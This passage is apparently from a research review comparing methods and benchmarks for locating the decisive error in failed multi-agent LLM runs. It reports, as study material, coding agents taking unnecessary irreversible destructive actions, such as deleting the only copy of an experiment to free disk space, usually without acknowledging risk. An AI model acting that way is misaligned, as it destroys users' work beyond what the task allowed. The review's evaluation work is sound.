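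Qi and colleagues describe a customer-service run that shows how this happens. An airline customer wants to change a booking and upgrade to business class for at most $200. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so the customer asks to upgrade only the outbound flight. At step 25, the agent agrees and correctly calculates the extra cost as $152. But the airline's rules, which are in the agent's instructions, require the same cabin on every flight in a booking. When the agent submits the change at step 27, the system prices both flights as business class, $725 in total, and the gift card doesn't cover it. The agent mistakes this for a payment problem, spends many steps trying other payment methods, and finally transfers the customer to a human.

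The annotators chose step 25, a polite message with correct arithmetic. The rejected payments in later steps are easier to notice. The agent also made an earlier mistake at step 13, where it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculation, but fixing that would not have made the partial upgrade possible. To choose correctly, a judge has to rule out both the first mistake and the most obvious ones.

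### Repaired errors

Errors that agents repair are the largest group of false leads in the only detailed count so far. Qi and colleagues took 50 failed runs, ten from each of the five parts of Who&When and AgentDebugBench, with 1,373 steps in total. Three computer science undergraduates read the runs and counted a step as an error only if all three marked it and each cited evidence, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted observation. They found 381 errors, more than a quarter of all steps. The original data sets had already labelled one critical error in each run, and the annotators followed the other 331 to the end of their runs.

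| What became of the error | Errors | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| It was the critical error | 50 | 1.0 |
| The agents repaired it later | 205 | 4.1 |
| Later steps still relied on it | 104 | 2.1 |
| Nobody repaired it, and nothing depended on it | 22 | 0.4 |

An error counted as repaired only if a later step revisited it and replaced the wrong claim or action. In one harmless error, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

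As a rough estimate from these counts, a judge that recognised every wrong step and then guessed among them would pick the critical one about 13% of the time (1 in 7.62). If it could also rule out the errors that the agents had repaired or never used, about three candidates would remain, and it would be right about 32% of the time. A judge that reads one step at a time can't rule these errors out, because an error looks the same whether or not an agent fixes it later.

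TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' method, tracks whether each error was repaired. Without this tracking, it found the critical step in 46.3% of customer-service runs instead of 52.8%, and in 16.3% of coding runs instead of 24.4%. For coding, that is 14 runs instead of 21 out of 86, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The pilot's categories are less reliable than its counts suggest. The annotators' kappa was 0.54 on which steps were errors and only 0.38 on what became of them. The paper reports that a category counted only if all three annotators agreed on it, yet all 331 errors have a category. With a kappa that low, the annotators must have settled their disagreements in some other way, so the 62% repair rate is a rough estimate. The total of 381 may well be too low, since it leaves out steps that only two annotators marked.

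Agents repair errors more often when the environment signals that something is wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task in 72%, because a failing test or an error trace led them to fix it. Command-line agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had no comparable feedback to confirm a fix. When nothing visibly breaks, an agent catches its first mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call these recovery results directional because the samples are smaller than for their main findings, and a language model judged whether the agent had noticed.

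Traverse's labels include mistakes that the agent recovered from, but its instructions to judges exclude them. The 72% suggests that this mismatch affects many of its coding runs, though that figure comes from the larger collection and the share in the benchmark itself may differ.

### Errors that leave no visible sign

In 84.1% of the failed coding and command-line runs, the last step was labelled correct (a figure caption in the same preprint gives 83.5%). Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent, because the end of the run gives no sign of what went wrong. A judge that works backwards from the end would therefore have no sign of the error to start from.

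The share of failed runs that end on a correct step overstates how often a mistake goes unnoticed. Half of the failed coding runs and 43% of the failed command-line runs have no labelled mistake, so they end on a correct step by definition. If the published shares cover all failed runs, as the definition implies, then among failed runs with a labelled mistake, about 41% of the coding runs and 78% of the command-line runs end on a correct step. Many runs would also end on a correct step by chance, because most steps in any run are correct.

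Qi and colleagues offer better evidence that a decisive error can look fine. For each critical error in TrajErrBench, annotators recorded what it contradicted.

| What the critical error contradicts | Customer service | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| The task instructions | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| Something earlier in the run | 46.3% | 24.1% |
| Something in the same step | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Almost no critical errors contradict themselves. To spot one, a judge has to compare the step with an instruction or tool result that may be dozens of steps away, as with the cabin rule in the airline run. Annotators agreed only moderately on these categories (kappa of about 0.4), but so few errors fall in the last row that many disagreements must have been about whether an error conflicted with the instructions or with the earlier record.

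Whether judges find late errors more easily than early ones probably depends on the agents and on how the judge reads. When the decisive steps in TraceElephant were sorted into early, middle and late ones, the judge found 8% of the early steps, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones in runs by the Magentic-One team. Chen and colleagues, who ran this analysis, suggest that an early planning mistake shows no effect until much later, while a late mistake often conflicts with nearby evidence. But a judge that tends to pick late steps would produce the same pattern, and the other two systems showed no such trend. On Traverse, accuracy was lowest in the domain where first mistakes come latest.

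Some errors don't change the outcome. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The run counted as solved, but the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A safety audit of the whole collection found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task. Three quarters were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them. A simple search for suspicious commands missed 77%. The two models used for the audit disagreed on how many solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, and their counts ranged from 3 to 14. Such a run has no decisive step as Who&When defines it, because it didn't fail. Tests made only of failed runs therefore can't measure whether a judge would find the deletion.

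### Evidence missing from the log

Sometimes the log doesn't contain what a judge needs to recognise the error. Many records, including the Who&When logs, leave out the prompts and context that the agents received. They may also leave out the full result of a tool call or the content of a web page as the agent saw it, and the page may have changed since.

In the invented run, the reader writes "amounts in euros" although the column is labeled US dollars. If the log contains the note but not the file, step 4 looks correct, and the first visible problem is the ledger mismatch at step 9. If the log also omits the planner's message to the reader, the judge can't tell whether the reader misread the file or followed a bad instruction, and so can't tell whether the reader or the planner is responsible.

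Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters. They recorded every request to the language model and its response, plus a description of each system, including its agents, prompts and code. They then removed parts of the record and had GPT-4o judge the same 220 failed runs again. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once or used tools to open the inputs and outputs of individual steps. In this experiment it also had the correct answer or the test result.

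| What the judge could see | Agent, whole log | Step, whole log | Agent, with tools | Step, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

The paper's gain of "up to 76%" in step accuracy is the rise from 17% to 30%, or about 29 more runs out of 220. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose by 12 points, a smaller relative gain because the judge could already guess the agent fairly well from the outputs. Every row uses the same runs and labels, so this is good evidence that missing records lower accuracy.

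The size of the effect may depend on the labelling rule. In TraceElephant, an agent responsible for checking others' work is blamed for any error it lets through. A judge can apply this rule only with information about which agent had that responsibility, which the system description contains. The description would probably matter less under LongRCA's rule, which never assigns blame for a missed check. Judges stronger than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, might also gain more or less from the same records.

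Chen and colleagues let the judge test its diagnoses in a working copy of the system. The judge first proposed up to three steps that might be wrong. The program then replayed the run up to each one, changed the input so that the agent would avoid the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps went as expected. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which is about seven more runs with the step correctly identified, and agent accuracy hardly changed. When the judge did not have the correct answer, step accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%. Because the replay stops after three steps, it can show whether the agent's behaviour improves locally, but not whether the correction would have made the run succeed.

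Even with the full record, the judge missed the decisive step in seven runs out of ten. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on 200 LongRCA runs, using a method that first gathers suspicious records and then chooses among them. The gathering stage made the labelled step much more likely to be among the evidence, but it improved the final answer less. A judge can therefore be given the decisive step and still choose another.

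### Information that the answer does not use

Numbering the steps more than doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on the short Who&When logs, which suggests that a judge can find the right event and still give the wrong answer. In an October 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues, who also tested the recent commercial models on Who&When, examined whether the internal state of a small open model contains the location of the error even when the model's answer is wrong.

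The researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they trained on the model's internal numbers. The model reads the log once, without answering. At the end of each step $k$, they take the list of numbers $x_k$ that one layer of the model holds at that point, rescale it to $\hat x_k$ and compute a score:

$$s(x_k) = w^\top \hat x_k + b, \qquad \hat t = \arg\max_k\, s(x_k)$$

The predicted step is the one with the highest score. The weights $w$ and $b$ are trained on logs with known decisive steps, with the labelled step as 1 and every other step as 0. The model doesn't change. The table compares the probe with the best of three prompting procedures and with an intervention in the model, explained below. All figures are exact step accuracy.

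| Model | Generated: best prompt | Generated: probe | Generated: intervention | Hand-crafted: best prompt | Hand-crafted: probe | Hand-crafted: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 1B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
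| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

For Qwen 7B on the generated logs, the three prompting procedures score between 11.1% and 14.3%, and the probe scores 47.6%. That is close to the 50.8% that Claude Opus 5 reached with a prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these models encode much more about the failure than they express, and call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". (A few figures in the paper's text differ from its table. The ones above come from the table.)

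The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe has learned from labelled logs and the prompted model has not. The probe may have learned what the labelled steps in these data sets have in common, such as their position, the agent that usually speaks there or the look of a message containing failed code. Each group of logs comes from one kind of system, with recurring roles and formats, so a classifier could learn these patterns without judging the error. The best fixed rules based on position alone get only 16% on the generated logs and 12% on the hand-crafted ones, but several surface features together could do much better. The probe's strong performance on a model with half a billion parameters is also suspicious.

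Another problem is that a language model reads left to right, so the numbers at the end of step $k$ depend only on the text up to that point. The probe's score for a step therefore can't reflect whether an agent repaired the error later. In the invented run, the probe would score the wrong file at step 2 before the model had read about the right one at step 3. The probe can learn which steps resemble those annotators usually blame, but it can't trace an error's consequences, as the labelling rule requires.

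The choice of layer could also inflate the scores. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate probe at two points in every layer, or 56 probes for the 28 layers of Qwen 7B, and they don't report how they chose the one in the table. If they chose the one that did best on the test logs, its score would be partly luck. There are only 28 hand-crafted test logs, so a probe with a true accuracy of 15% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of several dozen could reach 28.6% by chance. Neighbouring layers produce similar probes, which would reduce this effect.

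The intervention, which the paper calls *grafting*, gives somewhat better evidence. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that each decide how much weight to give to every earlier piece of text. For each head, Zheng and colleagues added up the weight $z_t$ that it gave to the tokens of each step when the model was about to answer:

$$\alpha_s = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{step } s} z_t$$

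The head "votes" for the step with the largest total. Using the labelled training logs, the researchers kept up to five heads whose votes most often matched the label. They also picked up to five "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives as its answer. On a new log, they took the most common vote of the first group and changed the output $z_i$ of each writer head to favour that step's number:

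$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{\text{last}}\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that most raises the score of the chosen number, $\beta$ sets the strength of the change, and the fraction scales the change to the size of the heads' normal output $z_{\text{last}}$.

Grafting found the step more often than any of the three prompting procedures for every model on both groups of logs. But the best prompt identified the agent more often than grafting in three of the 14 comparisons. For Qwen 7B on the hand-crafted logs, agent accuracy was 32.1% with grafting and 64.3% with the best prompt.

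Choosing five heads leaves much less room for fitting quirks of the data than training thousands of weights does. The heads attend from the end of the log, so their votes can reflect later repairs. But the researchers still used labels to choose them, and a head that tends to attend to a certain position could have matched the labels often enough to be chosen. The method also favours long steps because it adds up the weights within each step. Grafting pushes the answer towards the heads' votes, so the gain shows that the votes are more accurate than the answers without grafting, but not that the heads have identified the cause of the failure.

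Two simple controls would help to settle this. One is to train the same classifier on only the position, length and author of each step and see how close it comes to the probe. The other is to train the probe on the generated logs and test it on the hand-crafted ones, where the agents and formats are different. The paper reports neither. It also leaves open whether larger judges have a similar gap, because it probes only models of up to 7 billion parameters.

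## Methods built to find the decisive step

Researchers can read a model's internal values only if the model is open. With commercial models they have to improve the answer without that access, and most do so by splitting up the task. The three procedures tried on Who&When split up the reading. Newer methods also split up the reasoning, with one prompt to look for mistakes, another to trace their consequences and a last one to choose the decisive step. A few teams instead train a model to find the step.

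The fairest test of such a method is how much it improves on *direct prompting*, in which the same model gets the whole run in one prompt. Some papers don't report that comparison.

### Checking steps against explicit rules

AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues published with their 115 labelled runs, borrows from software engineering the practice of writing down what must hold whenever one part of a program calls another. A language model first turns the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the company's policy if there is one, into *global constraints* that apply to every run. It then writes *dynamic constraints* for each run, based on the task and what the agent has seen. In the paper's example, a shop agent looks up a product and tells the customer there are 11 T-shirt options. One dynamic constraint requires that number to match the tool's response, so AgentRx recounts the options.

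Each constraint $C$ has a *guard* $G_C$, which decides whether it applies at step $k$ (for example, only if the step calls a certain tool), and an *assertion* $\Phi_C$, which either holds or fails. Code checks the simple assertions, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. The program collects every failure with its evidence $e$ in a log:

$$V = \{(k, C, e) : G_C(k) = 1 \text{ and } \Phi_C(k) = \text{violated}\}$$

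A judge then reads the run, this log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about nine types of failure. It names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and it may override the log.

In the invented travel-spending run, a constraint on the year would flag step 2, where the reader opens the 2024 file, and a constraint on the currency would flag the note at step 4. The log would list both violations in the same way, so the judge would still have to notice that the reader corrected the first one.

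Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5, repeating each configuration three times. The table gives exact step accuracy.

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Direct prompting | With violations | With violations and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service (τ-bench) | 29 | 36 | 32.2% | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Incident response (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.9% | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 31.8% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
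| Magentic-One, at most 50 steps | 27 | – | 42.0% | 45.7% | 46.9% |

The gain is large only on the retail runs. The best variant there had the judge choose the step in one call and the type of failure in a second, and reached 54.0%, or about 16 of the 29 runs instead of 9. That figure is probably too high because it is the best of several variants tested on the same runs. But all six variants that included violations beat direct prompting, scoring at least 36.8%, so we can be fairly confident that including them helps. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, adding both violations and the checklist raised accuracy from 32.2% to 41.4%.

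The retail agent works under a written policy, which gives AgentRx definite rules to check, but Flash and Magentic-One have no such policy. On the full Magentic-One set, the judge did worse with the violations. These runs contain 6.7 failures on average, so even a correct list of violations is mostly false leads. Barke and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the logs, because for this set the model wrote all its constraints at once after reading the whole run. For the shorter runs in the last row, it wrote them step by step, and the gain was 5 points, or between one and two runs out of 27.

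### Tracing an error back through the steps that relied on it

*FALAT* presents a method of the same name that, before choosing the decisive step, tries to work out which wrong steps only carry forward an earlier mistake. A list of violations doesn't show this.

The method starts by having a model write down how the task ought to go. It gives the model the question, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between. With those steps, the model's description could carry over the agents' early mistake, as the later steps of the Fort Lauderdale run did.

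Next, the model summarises the run at three levels of detail and picks out candidate steps. This first selection is broad, since a step qualifies if it contributed to the outcome, if it departs from the expectation, or if the agent's reasoning, action and result don't match.

The model then labels how each candidate relates to the later ones. There are six labels, and the invented run has an example of each:

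| Label | Meaning | Example in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | The later step builds on the earlier one | 4 → 6: the analyst adds up the mislabelled amounts |
| Error shift | The later step brings in a new deviation | 3 → 4: the reader has the right file but writes the wrong currency |
| Correction | The later step repairs the earlier one | 2 → 3: the reader replaces the 2024 file |
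| Redundancy | The later step repeats the earlier one | 6 → 7: the planner redoes the addition |
| No influence | The later step doesn't use the earlier one | 2 → 5: the analyst never uses the 2024 file |
| Dead end | Nobody uses the earlier step's output | 9 → 10: the planner ignores the error message |

The correction label rules out step 2, and the dead-end label rules out step 9, whose error message makes it a tempting choice. The follow-up label moves the blame from step 6 back to step 4. The model keeps three of the remaining candidates and checks whether each one introduced the error itself and whether fixing it would have led to the right answer. It picks the earliest step that passes, then compares it with its neighbours, up to two steps away on each side, and argues for and against each. The method never reruns the agents, so the model only predicts the effect of a correction.

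CHIEF, a method by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), also works backwards. It turns the log into a graph of causes and effects, follows the graph back from the failure and leaves out deviations that the agents later repaired. *FALAT* compares the two methods on Who&When, using the same three models for both.

| Model | CHIEF, generated logs | FALAT, generated logs | CHIEF, hand-crafted logs | FALAT, hand-crafted logs |
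|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 42.0% | 13.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0% | 38.0% | 10.3% | 29.1% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 46.0% | 17.0% | 25.9% |

FALAT beats CHIEF in all six comparisons. But the paper has no scores for direct prompting with these three models, so we can't tell how much FALAT improves on simply asking the same model. Its direct-prompting figures come from an earlier paper and cover other models. The best of those, Claude Sonnet 4, found the decisive step in 38.8% of the generated logs and 18.9% of the hand-crafted ones.

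The paper also tests the method with one part removed at a time, using GPT-5.4 mini. Without the dependency labels, which are the method's main idea, accuracy falls from 42.0% to 37.3% on the generated logs (about six logs) and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the hand-crafted ones (about two logs). Removing the three-level summary lowers accuracy more, by 10 points on the generated logs and 5 points on the hand-crafted ones. Removing the expectation lowers accuracy by 5.5 points on the generated logs and doesn't change it on the hand-crafted ones.

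### Following each error to its repair or its effect

Qi and colleagues built TrajDebug around their finding that agents repair most of their own errors. TrajDebug records what happened to each error and passes on only those that could still have affected the final outcome.

To fit long runs into a prompt, a model first writes three versions of every step, of at most 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. Later prompts get the long version of nearby steps and the short version of distant ones. The model then goes through the run step by step and looks for conflicts with the task, the earlier record, or the step itself. For every conflict, it must quote word for word both the wrong content and the text it contradicts, or the method drops the finding.

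Another prompt groups findings that contradict the same thing, so that an agent who breaks one rule in a plan, an action and a check has made one error and not three. The method then sorts the errors by two questions:

| | No trace at the end of the run | Trace at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repaired the error | Drop | Keep, if the repair took more than half of the run |
| Agent never repaired it | Drop | Keep |

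An unrepaired error leaves a trace if it caused something irreversible, such as a wrong order, or if later steps or the final state still reflect it. A repaired error counts only if it used up so much of the run that the agent may have had no time left to recover. Qi and colleagues set this limit at one half and report no tests of other values.

In the airline run, where the agent promised a business-class upgrade on one flight only, the first stage produced 15 findings, which the second grouped into nine errors. The agent had fully repaired five of them, which left four candidates: the forgotten insurance fee (step 13), the promise to upgrade one flight (step 25), a split payment that the system doesn't support (step 33) and repeated attempts with the same gift card (step 39). The model's answer to the last prompt was step 25, which the annotators had also chosen. Its stated reasons were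 that the payment errors would not have arisen without the promise, and that the agent would still have made the promise if it had corrected the fee.

Qi and colleagues ran the method with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on seven sets of runs. Average exact step accuracy rose from 25.7% with direct prompting to 34.1%. Accuracy rose on every set, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

Part of this gain may come from the compression. For direct prompting, Qi and colleagues truncated long steps and capped the total length, while TrajDebug works from summaries that cover the whole run. When they gave TrajDebug the same truncated text, its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.0% on the customer-service runs and from 24.4% to 15.1% on the coding runs, below direct prompting in both cases. Truncation probably affects the later stages most, because they have to quote evidence that it has removed. Qi and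 colleagues don't report results for a single prompt with the compressed run, which would separate the effect of compression from that of the rest of the method.

### Comparing an action with the instruction before it

RCTA (Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution) comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also built LongRCA Bench. It addresses whether an agent that acted wrongly was told to do so by another agent, a question that arises whenever agents assign each other work.

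The method cuts the log into segments of at most 80 steps and, where possible, at most 32,000 characters. A model summarises each segment and lists suspicious step numbers, and another prompt arranges the summaries into an outline of the run. The program then fetches the original text of up to 80 suspicious steps. For each step by an agent that carries out or checks work, it adds the latest earlier instruction addressed to that agent, if the log has one. The final prompt has the model compare the step with the instruction and name the instruction if it already contained the error, or the agent's step if the agent departed from a sound instruction. A program checks that the named role and step exist in the log and prompts the model again if they don't.

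In the invented run, RCTA would compare the planner's request from step 1 with the reader's note at step 4. The planner didn't mention the file's currency in the request, so the error originated with the reader.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 1,140 runs, RCTA found the labelled step in 24.1%, compared with 7.6% for a direct prompt given the whole log. It named the responsible role in 51.1%, compared with 26.2% for the direct prompt and 40.3% for always naming the most-blamed role. The largest gain in finding the step was on SWE-bench Pro, where RCTA found 49 of 128 and the direct prompt found 2. The smallest was on VitaBench, where RCTA found 27 of 108 and the direct prompt found 21.

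RCTA also loses less accuracy than direct prompting on long runs. It scores 34.8% on the shortest fifth of runs and 23.6% on the longest, with its lowest scores in between, while direct prompting loses nearly all its accuracy. So accuracy doesn't have to fall sharply with length, although the longest runs are also mostly of the kind on which RCTA does best.

Much of this success may come from RCTA's last prompt following LongRCA's rule for faulty instructions. Zhang and colleagues examined 80 runs with logged instructions. Removing the added instructions lowered RCTA's accuracy at finding the step by 27 points in the 41 runs where the label was an instruction, and made no difference in the other 39. On a test like TraceElephant, where the labeled step can belong to a checker that missed an error, the same comparison would sometimes steer the judge away from the label.

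Zhang and colleagues also tested RCTA on Who&When, whose labels they did not create. With the same model, it found the decisive step in 41.8% of the logs. It still ranked first, but its lead was about 5 points instead of 11.

### Votes and second opinions

ECHO, by Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), has several analysts read the log at different levels of detail and then takes a vote. On LongRCA Bench it reached 13.2%, second to RCTA. On the 200-run sample that Zhang and colleagues used for five models, it beat direct prompting with each model, by 1.5 to 9.5 points.

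Voting can help even when each analyst is usually wrong, as long as the wrong answers scatter. Suppose five analysts each name the right step 30% of the time and no two of them ever agree on a wrong one. Then two correct votes are enough to win, and the chance of getting at least two is

$$1 - 0.7^5 - 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^4 \approx 47\%$$

The assumption is generous. If all five are drawn to the same error message, the vote confirms the mistake.

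RAFFLES, by Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), uses criticism instead of a vote. A judge proposes a step, evaluators check it, and the judge revises its choice based on their comments. This should catch answers that contradict the log. It is less likely to help when the proposed step is wrong but not decisive, unless the evaluators also trace the error's effects to the end of the run.

### Labels from replayed runs

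All the methods so far use a general model without further training. Training a model for this task requires many labelled runs, and a person needs about half an hour to label each one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore made labels for *AgenTracer* by replaying failed runs. They correct one step and let the run continue from there, and if it then succeeds, that step is a candidate for the label. The Who&When annotators could only imagine the effect of such a correction.

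According to scores that *FALAT* quotes from the AgenTracer paper, the trained 8-billion-parameter model, AgenTracer-8B, found the decisive step in 37.3% of the generated Who&When logs and 20.7% of the hand-crafted ones. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, found it in 5.6% and 3.5% with a direct prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, did about as well as AgenTracer-8B, at 38.8% and 18.9%. Training can thus make a small model about as accurate as a large one from 2025, which matters to anyone who has to check thousands of runs.

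A label based on a single replay can fall on a harmless step if the rerun succeeds by luck. Repeating each replay alongside a control would reduce this noise but multiply the compute required.

FAMAS, by Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), also reruns failed tasks, but without correcting anything. It compares the repeated runs and ranks actions using statistics that software testers use to find faulty code, by looking for lines that run more often when a program fails than when it works.

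### A reward for marking wrong steps

Scout is a 4-billion-parameter localizer trained with reinforcement learning to label each step of a run as correct or wrong. Most steps are correct, so if Scout earned a point for each accurate label, it could score very well by never reporting an error.

An obvious remedy is to measure the two kinds of step separately. Let $r_+$ be the share of correct steps that the model marks as correct, and $r_-$ the share of wrong steps that it marks as wrong. Averaging them gives both kinds the same weight, however rare the wrong steps are. But a model that calls every step correct has $r_+ = 1$ and $r_- = 0$, so it still earns one half on every faulty run. Scout's reward multiplies the two shares and adds a term $v$ for the verdict on the run:

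$$R = r_+ \, r_- + v$$

Now the same lazy policy earns nothing from the first term.

The difference is largest early in training, when the model has little skill. Suppose it wrongly flags a share $f$ of correct steps and catches a share $h$ of wrong ones. Suppose also that half of the training runs contain no error, and that a run without errors earns $1-f$ under either rule. Leaving the verdict term aside, the expected rewards are

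$$\text{average: } \tfrac12(1-f) + \tfrac14(1-f+h), \qquad \text{product: } \tfrac12(1-f)(1+h)$$

Never flagging anything scores 0.75 under the average and 0.5 under the product. Under the average, flagging steps raises the score only if $h > 3f$, where $h$ is the share of wrong steps caught and $f$ is the share of correct steps wrongly flagged. A model that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps therefore has to catch more than 15% of the wrong ones to beat never flagging. Under the product, the condition is $h > f/(1-f)$, so the same model has to catch only more than 5.3%. The product can therefore reward flagging by a model early in training that is only slightly better than chance, while the average would push that model to stop flagging.

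The product gives no extra reward for finding the *first* wrong step. Suppose a 40-step run goes wrong at step 15 and never recovers, so that steps 15 to 40 are all wrong. A model that flags every step from 20 onwards has $r_+ = 1$ and $r_- = 21/26$, so the product is 0.81, although the model missed the first wrong step by five steps.

### The same methods on other teams' tests

Qi and colleagues ran AgentRx and CHIEF with Qwen3-235B, the same model as TrajDebug, which shows how these methods perform outside their own papers. All figures are exact step accuracy.

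| Set of runs | Average steps | Direct prompting | AgentRx | CHIEF | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated | 9 | 42.1% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 48.4% |
| AgentDebugBench, GAIA | 29 | 33.3% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| TrajErrBench, τ²-Bench | 29 | 42.8% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 52.8% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 52 | 17.2% | 25.9% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| AgentDebugBench, WebShop | 52 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
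| AgentDebugBench, ALFWorld | 60 | 9.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 26.0% |
| TrajErrBench, SWE-bench Pro | 120 | 17.4% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 24.4% |

AgentRx and CHIEF beat a plain prompt to the same model on only one of the seven sets, the hand-crafted Who&When logs, where CHIEF's lead was a single log. On the coding runs, AgentRx found 5 of the 86 decisive steps and CHIEF found 2. All seven models that Qi and colleagues prompted directly found more.

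The customer-service runs are the most surprising. In its own paper, AgentRx gained up to 22 points on retail service tasks, but here it loses 6.5 points on similar airline and retail tasks. The judge is different (Qwen3-235B instead of GPT-5), and so are the labels. The input may also differ, because Barke and colleagues gave AgentRx the tool descriptions and the policy as separate inputs, while Qi and colleagues write that every method received only the failed run and the fact that it had failed. AgentRx turns policies into checks, so it will do worse if it has to extract the policy from the log first.

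FALAT's scores differ even more between papers. Its best result is 46.0%, on Who&When logs of at most ten steps. On the full LongRCA Bench it scored 2.8%, about a third of direct prompting's score. The two tests used different models (MiniMax 2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), different labels and runs of very different length, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

A faulty copy of the method probably isn't the main cause. Zhang and colleagues also ran FALAT on all of Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it scored within the 30.4% to 36.4% range of their five rival methods. The scores reported in *FALAT*, combined over both groups of logs, are between 35% and 40%. But the simple reading procedures scored in the same range as FALAT on the same logs with the same model, which suggests that much simpler methods can achieve most of what FALAT does on Who&When.

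The 200-run sample shows how much depends on the model:

| Model | Direct prompting | FALAT | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 2.5% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 14.5% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

FALAT beats direct prompting with three of the five models. The 2.8% on the full set, which FALAT scored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is therefore a poor guide to its performance in general. Model strength alone can't explain when FALAT helps, because it did better than direct prompting with Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest of the five at direct prompting, and worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest.

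One reason for such swings is that errors compound across a chain of prompts. Suppose the decisive step gets into the first selection 95% of the time, then survives the pruning in 85% of those cases, reaches the last three in 75% of the remaining cases and wins the final choice in 60% of the cases still left. The method is then right in $0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.75 \times 0.60 = 36\%$ of runs. If another model or longer runs lower each of these rates by 20 points, the result is 11%. A judge with a single prompt makes fewer decisions and can't discard the right step early. Because a chain can, TrajDebug lets the model choose a step outside the candidate list in the last prompt, if it can give strict evidence for that step.

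### Who ran the comparison, and on how many runs

In all three papers that compare several published methods, the paper's own method scores highest. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers adjust their method until it works on their data, then run the others with the published prompts, on a model and log format those prompts weren't written for. The effect can be as large as the reported gains. CHIEF's accuracy on the generated Who&When logs ranges from 27.0% with GPT-5.4 mini to 41.3% in Qi and colleagues' test with Qwen3-235B. That 14-point difference is about the size of FALAT's largest lead over CHIEF.

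Comparisons with older methods can also contain errors. Barke and colleagues compared their own direct prompt with the best Who&When procedure on 16 Magentic-One runs, chosen because the two data sets agree on the decisive step. In their table, the older procedure finds the right step in 9 runs but the right agent in only 1. Both counts can't be correct if the procedure names the agent that acted at the chosen step, as step-by-step reading does.

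Most of the test sets are small. On the 86 coding runs, TrajDebug got 21 right and direct prompting got 15. That 7-point lead could be chance, since its standard error is about 6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. A run-by-run comparison would be more precise. Chance is an unlikely explanation for TrajDebug's lead on the 400 customer-service runs, where it got 211 right and direct prompting got 171. It is also an unlikely explanation for RCTA's lead of more than 16 points over direct prompting on the 1,140 runs of LongRCA Bench.

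A method's results can also vary when it is repeated on the same data. Zhang and colleagues applied RCTA three times to the same 30 runs and got 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%. Any two repetitions chose the same step in only 50% to 57% of the runs. Barke and colleagues report three passes, but the other papers mostly report one, so a difference of a few points between two methods may be no larger than the difference between two passes of the same method.

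These methods also need more compute than direct prompting, which makes one call to the model. An average LongRCA log has about 182,000 characters, so RCTA splits it into at least six segments and makes at least eight calls. If TrajDebug uses one prompt to compress each step and another to check it, an average coding run requires about 240 calls before the sorting starts. Zhang and colleagues state that their comparison doesn't establish an advantage at equal compute. A useful control would be to use the same compute to ask the plain question many times and take the most common answer.

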